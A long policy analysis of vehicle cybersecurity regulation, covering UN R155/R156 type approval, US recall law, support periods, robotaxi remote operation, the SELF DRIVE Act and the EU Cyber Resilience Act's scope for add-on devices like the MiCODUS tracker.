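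A fix that only makes the telematics unit reject unsigned software leaves the brakes as the authority tested them, so the braking approval remains valid. If the fix also changes how the brake controller responds to messages, the manufacturer may need an extension of the braking approval, possibly with new tests.

The rules for cybersecurity approval are less clear. UN R155 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance, which, read literally, covers almost any security fix. The authority can accept that the car still complies or carry out a further assessment. The regulation sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't specify whether the manufacturer must wait for it. A manufacturer shouldn't have to leave a known braking flaw unfixed while it waits, so the rule should let it send urgent security fixes first,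 then notify the authority immediately.

UN R156 also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to steering under UN Regulation No. 79, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read it through the diagnostic port and compare it with the approval.

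Type approval mainly concerns cars still in production, which causes difficulties when manufacturers update older ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to allow separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May version also clarified that a manufacturer could extend an approval for an update to registered cars after production had ended. In September the UN working party only asked for an amended text for its next session, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Until governments settle the matter, the approval route will be least certain for older cars, which most need their software repaired.

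ISO 24089 is the industry standard closest to UN R156, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. It covers the company's organisation, the servers that send updates, the vehicles that receive them and the running of each update campaign. The UN's guidance on UN R156 refers to ISO 24089, but manufacturers don't have to follow the standard.

### Delivery and proof

UN R156 requires manufacturers to be able to tell users, before an over-the-air update starts, what it is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. The car must have enough power to finish the update. If the update fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. If installing the update on the move could be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure that nobody can drive the car during installation. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to issue updates or owners to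 accept them.

How a security fix reaches cars makes a large difference. In January 2015 BMW fixed a flaw, found by ADAC, that let attackers unlock about 2.2 million cars. It switched on encryption over the cars' existing connection, and owners had to do nothing. FCA, by contrast, had to get every Jeep owner a USB stick or a dealer appointment. It also had the mobile operator Sprint block the traffic the attack relied on, which gave unrepaired cars some protection straight away.

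Manufacturers that can't reach a car wirelessly have to write to its owner. In Germany they get the addresses from the vehicle register, but according to Noerr only for a safety-relevant defect, a significant environmental defect or another breach of the rules. A manufacturer may therefore have to show that a privacy flaw breaches UN R155 or another rule before it can request the addresses.

The main weakness of UN R156 is that the records it requires don't include the number of cars that installed an update. The manufacturer must only list the target cars, confirm that the update suits them, and be able to tell each user whether the installation succeeded. The RXSWIN doesn't always show whether a car has the update either. A security fix that doesn't affect the approvals leaves the RXSWIN unchanged, so an inspector could read the same one from a repaired car and an unrepaired car. Governments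 could close this gap by requiring manufacturers to report the share of target cars that have installed each security fix. Most manufacturers of connected cars could get this figure from their own backends.

### When a flaw is a safety defect in the United States

US recall law applies to defects related to "motor vehicle safety". The federal statute defines this as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The definition also includes "nonoperational safety", which covers dangers such as a parked car catching fire.

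The manufacturer usually decides whether a flaw is a safety-related defect. If it decides that it is, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. If it decides otherwise, NHTSA can investigate, hear the manufacturer's arguments and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. The repair is free for cars first sold up to 15 years before the recall notice.

A security flaw can lead to a recall before anyone is hurt, as the Jeep recall showed. In a draft enforcement bulletin in April 2016, NHTSA proposed treating a flaw that gave remote access to the brakes, steering or acceleration as a possible safety defect even without any known incident. The agency would have weighed the time since discovery, the expertise and equipment an attacker needs, how much is publicly known about the system, and the window of opportunity. The attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 uses almost the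 same factors, so officials could disagree about a recall for the same reasons that assessors disagree about a score.

Data theft normally falls outside recall law, and the Volkswagen leak would have too. Car theft is harder to classify. In 2023 a group of state attorneys general asked for a recall of the Hyundais and Kias without immobilizers. NHTSA replied that it had not found a safety defect or a breach of its standards, and noted that the thefts involved criminals breaking open the steering column. But hacking a Jeep's brakes to hurt someone would also be a crime, so criminal conduct can't be the whole distinction. A better one is that hacked brakes fail to do what the driver asks, whereas a stolen car usually works normally and crashes because of the thief's driving. Still, the attorneys general had a point, because the thefts were easy to predict and endangered other road users.

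The classification matters because, when a flaw falls outside recall law, the manufacturer does not have to write to owners, repair the flaw free of charge or report each quarter how many cars it has fixed. FCA's recall reached nearly all of its cars in two years, while Hyundai and Kia's voluntary anti-theft update reached well under half in almost the same time. The comparison is imperfect because many of the Hyundais and Kias were older and some owners may have doubted that the update worked. But the gap is large enough that a legislator could reasonably extend the notice and reporting duties to flaws that let strangers take or track a car, without classifying them as safety defects.

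### How long support should last

Under UN R155, a manufacturer's duties last as long as any car of the type is in use. The German car industry association, VDA, argues in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025) that manufacturers cannot meet this open-ended duty, because they have to choose a car's hardware years before anyone knows what attacks it will face, and some defences can't be added once production has stopped. Makers of tools and standard software support their products only for limited periods, and keeping old development tools running ties up scarce engineers.

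VDA wants UN R155 to include a defined end of cybersecurity support, after which the manufacturer would only have to observe the product passively, as it must for any other defect. Manufacturers would sort a car's electronics into categories, such as parts that affect driving, parts with online connections, and optional online services. They or their suppliers would set a minimum support period for each category. VDA does not propose a number of years.

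ADAC and seven associations, mostly from the repair, parts and tyre trades, reject the idea in *Cybersecurity im Fahrzeugbestand sichern* (2026). They argue that ending support would in practice end the car's life, on a date the manufacturer chooses and at the owner's expense. Many of the signatories earn their living from older cars, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. According to ADAC's *Verhinderung einer Absenkung bzw. Befristung von Cybersecurity-Vorgaben an die Hersteller* (2026), UN bodies are already discussing a shorter cybersecurity duty for manufacturers.

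Cars last a long time compared with other connected products. S&P Global Mobility put the average age of cars and light trucks on US roads at 12.8 years in 2025, and the European manufacturers' association ACEA gives about 12.5 years for cars in the EU. Google and Samsung promise seven years of updates for their leading phones. Carmakers seldom promise updates for a set number of years, and UN R155 doesn't require them to.

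Suppose the 700,000 cars in the example leave the road at an even rate between the ages of 10 and 30. If a fixed support period ends 15 years after production does, the cars will then be 15 to 22 years old, or 18.5 on average. At that average age, 11.5 of the 20 years remain, so an estimated 57.5% of the cars would still be in use.

| Support ends this long after production | Cars still on the road without support |
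| --- | --- |
| 5 years | 690,000 |
| 10 years | 580,000 |
| 15 years | 400,000 |
| 20 years | 230,000 |

With steady sales, these assumptions give an average age of just under 11 years. Real cars are older on average, so the figures are probably a little low. Even a promise of support for 15 years after production would leave more than half of these cars unsupported, and their owners would be the least able to replace them.

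Not every unsupported car would be in danger. Under the UN's interpretation document, which VDA quotes, a manufacturer may plan for the end of support, including by disconnecting functions that the law doesn't require. A car that no longer accepts remote commands is much harder to attack from another country. But newer car types in the EU need a mobile connection because they must be able to call the emergency services automatically after a crash. Cars can also lose their connection when a network closes, as some that were only a few years old did when US operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022. A manufacturer that relied on a lost connection for updates would have to send owners to a dealer.

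VDA is right that some old hardware can't support modern defences, and a law that requires them anyway will be enforced unevenly. But its proposal would let the manufacturer set the support period. The manufacturer bears only some of the harm from an attack on a 20-year-old car, so it would have an incentive to choose a short period. It can also design for a long one, by leaving spare computing capacity and demanding longer support from suppliers. A workable compromise would keep the lifetime duty for anything that can reach the brakes, steering or engine, even if the only remaining fix is to disconnect it. For entertainment and online services, the law could allow a fixed period and require the manufacturer to print the end date in the sales contract.

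### Fisker and the car with no manufacturer

A manufacturer can fulfill a duty to support a car until the end of its life only if it stays in business that long. Fisker, a California start-up that sold only one model, the electric Ocean, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. About 11,000 Oceans had been built, and most were less than a year old.

Under US law, a bankruptcy filing doesn't release a manufacturer from its recall duties, and the government's claim on those duties has priority over many other debts. But someone still has to write the software and pay the mechanics. In September 2024 Fisker told owners they would have to pay for labour on outstanding recall repairs, which the law requires to be free, and then withdrew the statement. American Lease, a New York company that rents cars to ride-hailing drivers, agreed to buy about 3,000 unsold Fisker Oceans, then learned that it couldn't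 simply move them from Fisker's servers to its own. Owners formed an association to find parts and keep the software working.

UN R155 has little force over a manufacturer that has stopped selling cars, because the threat of losing a certificate matters only to a company that wants to keep selling them. Germany raised the problem in May 2026 in a paper described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*. The paper asked what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production, and what happens to safety when a manufacturer ceases operations.

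One remedy is to require small manufacturers to deposit their source code, build tools and signing keys with a third party, who would release them to a successor if the manufacturer went bankrupt. The deposit would need very strong protection, because whoever stole the keys could send software to the whole fleet. It would also be of little use without engineers who understood the code. A bond paid on each car sold would fund such engineers for some years, but it would make entering the market more expensive. Established manufacturers could reasonably be exempt while they are financially sound. As a last resort, an authority needs the power and the technical means to have the cars' remote functions switched off, and manufacturers should have to show before approval that this can be done without disabling the car.

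### Protecting the people who report flaws

Outside researchers found the Jeep, BMW, Subaru and Kia flaws, but manufacturers have not always welcomed such work. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in London that stopped three academics from publishing weaknesses in an immobilizer chip that several carmakers used. The academics had told the chip's maker the year before. Their paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed. Volkswagen reasonably feared that thieves would use the details, since software could not repair the cars already sold. But the injunction also kept buyers and insurers from learning about a weakness that thieves might have found for themselves.

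In the United States, copyright law forbids bypassing digital locks on software. Since 2016 an exemption has let researchers do so in good faith on cars they lawfully acquired, and the Copyright Office reviews it every three years. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Despite these steps, companies can still sue and state prosecutors can still bring charges.

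The larger gap is that owning a car gives a researcher no right to test the manufacturer's backend servers, where a growing share of reported flaws lie. Manufacturers can fairly object to unlimited testing, because a careless test could disrupt service for every customer or expose their data. The law could protect a researcher who uses only their own account and car, stops once the flaw is proven, keeps no one else's data and gives the manufacturer a fixed time to repair the flaw before publication. Approval authorities could also require every manufacturer to publish a contact address and a policy that accepts such research. This would cost almost nothing and would fill the gap in UN R155's monitoring duty.

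### AI and the time left for a fix

AI tools can now do much of this research. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them, averaging 45 minutes per task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software, and that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Discovery can therefore outpace repair, though most of the reports were only weeks old and more of the flaws may still be fixed. Anthropic also described turning publicly listed flaws into working attacks, in some cases within a day.

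These tests covered general software, but cars contain a good deal of the same open-source code. Faster analysis also makes the period after a fix is released more dangerous. An attacker can compare the old and new software to see what the manufacturer fixed, then attack cars that don't yet have the update. If that comparison takes a day instead of weeks, a 99% completion rate after two years is much less reassuring than it was for the Jeep.

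Manufacturers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before launch and write fixes faster. AI does less to shorten the wait for an authority's decision, a test on real brakes or an owner's visit to a dealer. Regulators who want to know whether a fleet is safe should therefore ask what share of its cars had the fix after seven days and after 30, and should prioritize update methods that don't depend on the owner.

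## Additional requirements for vehicles that drive themselves

A driver who notices a car behaving strangely can brake, pull over and switch it off. People assessing the risks of ordinary cars often rely on that driver, for instance when they assume that a false dashboard warning will do little harm. In a robotaxi with no driver on board, the software or a remote operator has to detect an attack and choose a response.

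SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving in some conditions, such as on a motorway, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when asked. At Level 4 the vehicle doesn't need anyone ready to take over as long as it stays within its set conditions, and at Level 5 it doesn't need anyone ready to take over anywhere.

### False signs, false maps and false instructions

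An ADS perceives the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker at the roadside can deceive these sensors without touching the vehicle's software. Researchers have fired timed laser pulses at a lidar to make it register a nonexistent obstacle and, in later work, to hide a real one. The usual defence is to compare sensors, since a false lidar obstacle won't appear on camera. But the ADS then has to decide which sensor to rely on, and if it always brakes when they disagree, the attacker can make it brake at will.

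Many systems also compare what they detect with a detailed stored map. The developer sends map changes to the whole fleet, so a false entry reaches every vehicle. Deleting a stop sign from the map may do no harm if the cameras still detect it, but marking a main road as closed could push hundreds of vehicles onto side streets. Map changes therefore need the same protection as software updates, including a signature that the vehicle checks and a trial release to a few vehicles.

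Newer "end-to-end" designs, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, depend less on such maps but are harder to examine. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that their decisions are difficult to inspect and reproduce. After a crash, investigators could struggle to establish whether someone had tampered with what the vehicle's sensors detected.

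Driverless vehicles still depend on people. When a police officer waves traffic around an accident, a robotaxi may ask a remote worker what to do. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the EU countries' cybersecurity authorities, counts the links that allow remote control and monitoring among the ways into a vehicle's critical systems. How much an attacker gains depends on what the remote worker can do. A British paper for the UN, also from October, sorts remote support into four kinds, which carry different risks:

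| Kind of remote support | What the remote worker does | What an attacker with the same access could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination | Disables the automated driving until someone lifts the order | Strand vehicles |
| Fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them | Follow passengers |
| Assistance | Gives information while the ADS keeps driving | Mislead the vehicle |
| Driving | Does the driving | Crash it |

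Because one backend usually serves the whole fleet, even a modest power over each car can do a lot of harm. This can happen without an attacker. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, met thousands of dark traffic lights, and some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, which added to the congestion. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that this failure, along with traffic jams on 4 July, brought the company public scrutiny.

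If 3,000 vehicles request help at the same moment and 60 people each need 30 seconds per answer, the last vehicle waits 25 minutes. An attacker who could trigger those requests or block the answers could leave vehicles waiting without controlling any of them.

### When stopping is the wrong response

The normal response to a serious fault is to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, which US drafts call a minimal risk condition and the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. A Canadian proposal from September 2026 lists the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible stopping places, but only the parking spot is reasonably safe on a busy road.

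If vehicles stop whenever they detect a possible attack, an attacker can stop them just by appearing to attack. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A better rule would match the response to which systems the attacker may have reached. A vehicle that receives a forged command should ignore it and drive on. If the remote link may be compromised, the vehicle should disconnect it and use its own systems to finish the trip or park. It should stop at once only if its driving software, steering or brakes can no longer be relied on. The rule should also require the vehicle to be able to stop without the network.

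Remote termination is useful when an operator discovers that attackers have reached many vehicles, but it is also the function a saboteur would most want to control. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any order to stop many vehicles. Restarting them should require a separate credential, so that someone who steals the first one can't also put compromised vehicles back on the road.

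### Security inside a safety case

A safety case resembles the cybersecurity case in ISO/SAE 21434, but it has to show that the whole system is acceptably safe. Much of the evidence for an ADS is statistical. If a fleet drives 30 million miles without a particular kind of random failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that the failure happens less than once in 10 million miles. (The usual approximation divides three by the number of miles.)

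This calculation doesn't work for attacks, because attackers don't strike at random. Thirty million miles without a security incident may mean only that nobody has tried to attack the system. Hyundai and Kia's theft figures were low before 2020 for the same reason. Evidence about security has to come from people who try to break the system.

Take a hypothetical robotaxi company whose remote staff can suggest a route but can't steer. Its safety case claims that remote messages create no unreasonable risk of a crash. That claim rests on narrower ones:

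| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle acts only on messages from authorised staff | Each workstation signs its messages, and the vehicle rejects any that are unsigned, altered or old | Outside testers send forged, altered and repeated messages to a production vehicle, which obeys none |
| A harmful message from a genuine workstation can't cause a crash | The message is only a suggestion, and the ADS still checks for people, vehicles and signals | Staff send dangerous suggestions in simulation and on a test track |
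| One stolen account can't misdirect the fleet | Each session reaches one vehicle, and larger orders need two people | Testers take over an account in a copy of the backend and count the vehicles they can reach |
| The vehicle remains safe if the link fails | It can finish the trip or park without help | Engineers cut the link at random points and record where each vehicle stops |

The claim about harmful messages is the most valuable, because it should hold even if an attacker steals a workstation, but it is also the hardest to prove. A vehicle requests help when it cannot decide what to do, so it is least able to check the answer at that point. It might reject a suggestion to drive at a pedestrian but accept one to enter a flooded road, because it could not assess the water itself. Tests therefore need to include the situations that prompt requests for help. A company whose staff can steer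 remotely can't make this claim at all, and needs much stronger evidence that nobody else can use the controls.

The safety case also has to cover changes outside the vehicle. A new contractor in the control centre, or new software on its workstations, could make several of these claims false even if the vehicle's code does not change.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two instruments built on the same technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the members of a 1998 agreement, which include the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start bringing it into national law, but may give notice that it can't. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval under the same 1958 agreement as UN R155. According to a notice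 from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Under both the draft UN Regulation and the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR), a manufacturer must show that its automated driving system (ADS) is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the drafts, explains that the manufacturer demonstrates this through a safety management system and a safety case, which an authority or designated assessor reviews. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in service and report significant safety events. The drafters relied more on these duties than on pass-or-fail tests.

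The cybersecurity provisions of the UN Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems appear to be general. According to Inside Global Tech, systems must incorporate cybersecurity and software update capabilities. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes cybersecurity under the regulation as a duty over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with UN R155 and R156. Those two regulations contain the detailed duties, so a country that adopts the Global Technical Regulation without them has much less detailed cybersecurity requirements. The UN's cybersecurity group has agreed to review the provisions.

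Guidance on what manufacturers must report is also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to make any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit reportable, rather than only a compromise of one. It would also remove manipulation of the ADS control channel from the list of reportable events, which looks like a mistake because someone could misuse a remote channel without compromising any control unit in the vehicle. The forum expects to adopt the full guidance in March 2027.

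Remote operation is the largest gap. UN Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain has proposed first agreeing on definitions, without adding requirements, and then perhaps regulating what an automated driving system must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

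UN R155 doesn't fill the gap, because its duties extend to suppliers but not to customers, such as a robotaxi operator that buys vehicles. In April 2026 Britain pointed out that an operator under cyber attack could send vehicles unauthorised requests. Britain suggested that manufacturers should identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The cybersecurity group decided in the summer that the proposal needed more work, and didn't discuss it in September (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

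China is moving faster with its own binding rules. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions.

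### The SELF DRIVE Act and the trucking bill

The main American proposal is H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026. It would ban the sale of an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless the manufacturer had developed a safety case showing no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS. The manufacturer would show the safety case to NHTSA on request but would not need any authority to approve it before sale.

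The bill also calls for a cybersecurity plan with these parts:

- a written policy on how the manufacturer detects and responds to cyber attacks, unauthorised intrusions and false vehicle control commands
- a process to identify, assess and mitigate reasonably foreseeable cyber risks related to vehicle safety
- a process for preventive and corrective action, including incident response plans, intrusion detection and updates as circumstances change

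This resembles UN R155 in outline, but the bill has no list of threats to consider and requires no audit. The risk and corrective processes cover only risks related to vehicle safety, so a leak of passengers' journey data would probably fall outside them. The bill also has no rules for remote staff. It would create a national database of serious crashes involving automated vehicles, but an attack that stranded a thousand robotaxis without a crash wouldn't have to appear in it.

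A drafting error weakens the link between the plan and the safety case. The plan is the last item in a list of "competencies" in paragraph (4). The safety case must explain how the vehicle meets each competency in "paragraph (5)", which concerns a report to Congress. A court might well read the reference as paragraph (4), but a later draft should correct it.

The bill would require a vehicle that only an ADS can drive to let occupants order it to stop safely so they can get out. The stop control might not work during an attack, because the bill doesn't require it to be independent of the systems that an attacker is most likely to reach.

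A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026. In mid-June the full Energy and Commerce Committee had still not reached bipartisan agreement on it, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders intended to keep working on it as part of a larger transport bill, and it doesn't appear to have become law since.

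A separate House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), covers commercial trucks and buses. Despite the title of the article by Peters and colleagues, it had passed only the transport committee, by 62 votes to 2 in May. It too would require a safety case, which would have to show that the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. It goes much further on remote work. Remote drivers and assistants would need to hold the proper licence and be in the United States, and time spent monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A committee that includes labour and industry would recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for.

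Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is preparing new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until at least July 2027. Its suggested chapters include one on safety cases and one on remote assistance, but none is devoted to cybersecurity.

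### Britain's licensed operators

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 can bind operators, which UN R155 does not. Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can fine a company that breaks its obligations or suspend its authorisation, and giving false safety information can be a crime.

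Parliament left most of the detail to secondary rules, which the government has not yet completed. The government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The licensing rules could require operators to protect their workstations, limit what one account can do, and practise running the fleet after losing the remote link. An authority could then act directly against a careless operator, whereas the UN proposal would have the manufacturer warn the operator, its own customer.

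### Who should check the safety case

Developers generally prefer to certify their own safety cases. They know their systems better than any official, they change their software often, and waiting for approval could delay a fix. A safety case that describes security in detail would also help an attacker, so each additional copy adds some risk. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), whose members register vehicles and license drivers, supported the draft UN rules' focus on performance over prescribed designs. This supports flexible requirements, which either the manufacturer or an outside reviewer could apply.

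Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US coalition of consumer, safety and insurance groups, has long called for binding minimum standards, including one for cybersecurity. A company that writes its own safety case chooses the claims, the tests and the acceptable level of risk. If NHTSA sees the safety case only on request, it will probably ask for it after something has gone wrong.

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, wants a trained human on board. A driver could take over from an ADS that was making errors, but only if the brakes and steering still worked, so this would help little against an attack like the one on the Jeep. The union also has jobs to protect, but its concern about how many vehicles one remote worker handles makes sense for security too, because a tired person watching thirty screens is less likely to notice a false request. The trucking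 bill's requirement that staff work in the United States does less for security, since an attacker can use a stolen password from anywhere.

American law makes outside review harder because federal safety standards must be objective. According to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, the bill's competencies are not objective because they use words such as "appropriately" and "necessary". A manufacturer could use that wording to contest NHTSA's verdict on its safety case. Reviewers under the UN rules have more discretion, but they still need the expertise to challenge a developer's evidence, and few public authorities employ many people who have it.

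A regulator can use different methods for different parts of the safety case. Developers could certify most of it themselves if they file it confidentially before carrying passengers. Independent testers should first attack any system that can send commands to many vehicles, because one error there could affect the whole fleet before anyone had time to request the safety case. The tests in the worked example are objective enough to fit American law as well as type approval.

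## Covering chargers, apps and add-on devices

Attackers can also reach a car through products that its manufacturer didn't make. Bosch sold the Drivelog Connector, which owners plugged into the diagnostic port and used with a phone app. In February 2017 the security company Argus told Bosch about two flaws, one of which let an attacker send messages on the CAN bus that could stop the engine. Bosch published a warning within two months. Medam found no public record that Bosch notified the manufacturers whose cars the device could reach, and no rule found since would require Bosch to do so.

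UN R155 binds vehicle manufacturers. Home chargers, dashcams, trackers and phone apps mostly come under a different EU law, if any EU security law covers them.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) applies to hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. It also covers the maker's own online service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so a tracker's web platform counts as part of the tracker.

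The CRA does not apply to products that fall under the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation. Those are cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers, and the "systems, components and separate technical units" designed for them. In 2025 the Commission also excluded motorcycles.

Since 11 September 2026, product makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that could let malicious code into the product. This requirement does not cover a flaw that a researcher finds and nobody abuses.

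The product maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the single platform for these reports. The platform went live in September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). A report goes first to one country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

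The security and support duties start on 11 December 2027. Product makers will have to assess risks, protect data and commands from tampering, list each product's software components, publish a contact address for reporting flaws, and issue free security updates. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Makers, including those of dashcams, will have to show buyers the month and year in which support ends, which carmakers seldom do.

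For most products, the manufacturer assesses the product itself and declares that it conforms. Stricter procedures apply to listed categories, which include smart door locks but not chargers or car trackers. Breaching the main duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The CRA's reporting duty covers products already sold, but its other duties apply to those products only if the maker substantially modifies them from 11 December 2027. This cutoff applies to each unit rather than each model, so a charger first supplied in the EU on 10 December 2027 is subject only to the reporting duty, while an identical one supplied a day later is subject to all the duties. Many chargers and trackers will therefore stay in use for years without the CRA requiring their makers to update them.

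### Sorting 75 products

Medam, a researcher at the University of Detroit Mercy, proposed a procedure in November 2026 for deciding which regime covers a product. It consists of four questions:

1. Is the product a vehicle, or something designed exclusively to go into one? If so, it belongs to the vehicle regime, provided it is part of a type approved under UN R155 or a contract brings it within the manufacturer's CSMS. If neither is true, it falls outside both regimes.
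2. Does another EU law fully cover its cybersecurity? If so, it goes into a class called "other".
3. What form does it take? Online services need sorting function by function, because one server may do some work for a phone app and some for the car alone.
4. Who sells it, and is that company part of any manufacturer's risk assessment? The answer doesn't change the class, but it shows whether anyone responsible for the car is keeping an eye on the product.

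A further check is whether the product can read data from a vehicle or act on it. Medam applied the procedure to 75 products and put 47 under the CRA, 11 in the vehicle regime, 16 on the boundary and one in "other".

Of the 47 CRA products, 32 could reach a vehicle. Of those, 26 came from outside companies, and no manufacturer's risk assessment included these companies. These 26 products are the most similar to the Bosch device.

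In 12 of the 16 boundary cases, the law was clear enough but public sources lacked a fact needed to apply it, such as who had built a fleet platform. Another case was a manufacturer's online service that both regimes partly cover. The other three fall outside both regimes, because the CRA excludes them and no compulsory UN R155 approval applies. They include the braking computer in a heavy trailer and a tracker sold only for motorcycles, although the same tracker sold for cars would come under the CRA.

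Medam finalized the list of 77 products on 14 October 2026, before classifying any of them. The products came from the targets of the Pwn2Own Automotive contests, US and German security advisories about charging, and vehicle-related entries in the public CVE register of software flaws. Medam set aside two of the 77 because they were sold only outside the EU.

The percentages apply only to these records, not to the whole market. The sample included only products that were contest targets or had a published flaw, and flaws in manufacturers' apps and plug-in devices seldom appear in the register. Medam could confirm EU sales for only five products. The keyword lists were also written after a first look at the search results, and nobody else has repeated the classification. The sample is good evidence that the boundary causes problems for real products, but it can't show how many products on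 European roads are affected.

### Are add-on devices "components"?

The largest uncertainty comes from UN Regulation No. 10, which deals with electromagnetic interference between electronic equipment and vehicles. EU law defines a component as a device that can have its own type approval if a specific rule provides for it. Regulation No. 10 lets makers of add-on electronics apply for such an approval, though many devices can be sold without one.

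A dashcam maker could therefore argue that its product is a component because it could be approved, even if nobody ever applied for approval. The CRA would then exclude the dashcam, and UN R155 wouldn't cover it either, because approvals under that regulation are for whole vehicle types. One could instead argue that a dashcam is only "equipment", meaning goods that someone can add to a vehicle, which the exclusion doesn't mention.

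| Class | If add-on devices are equipment | If they are components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under the CRA | 47 | 25 |
| In the vehicle regime | 11 | 11 |
| Outside both | 3 | 25 |
| Partly under both | 1 | 1 |
| Facts missing | 12 | 12 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The 22 products that move are aftermarket entertainment units, dashcams, keyless-entry kits and trackers. Medam uses the equipment reading for the main count but doesn't claim to have settled the question. A lawyer's analysis, *Exclusions And Transitional Scope Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Gauci, 2025), also keeps systems under the CRA when companies sell them separately from an approved vehicle. The Commission's July 2026 guidance, which isn't binding, partly supports this reading. It puts parts that also fit other products under the CRA but excludes parts made exclusively for vehicles.

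The equipment reading makes more sense, because a test for radio interference doesn't protect against hacking. But the exclusion for vehicles applies even where no other law gives equal protection, so a manufacturer facing a fine would have a respectable argument. Legislators could end the dispute by limiting the exclusion to vehicles and parts covered by a UN R155 approval.

### The MiCODUS tracker

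The MV720 is a GPS tracker from the Chinese company MiCODUS, wired into the vehicle so that an owner can follow a stolen car and cut off its fuel remotely. iTnews' *GPS fleet tracker vulnerable, CISA warns* reports users in 169 countries. Industrial Cyber's *Severe vulnerabilities in vehicle GPS trackers affect critical infrastructure sector, BitSight discloses* reports that the company has 1.5 million devices installed in total.

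*MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)* (2022), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five flaws, two of them rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One was a master password built into the server that let an attacker send text-message commands as if from the owner's phone. The other was that trackers obeyed text-message commands without checking who had sent them. An attacker could see where a vehicle was and cut off its fuel.

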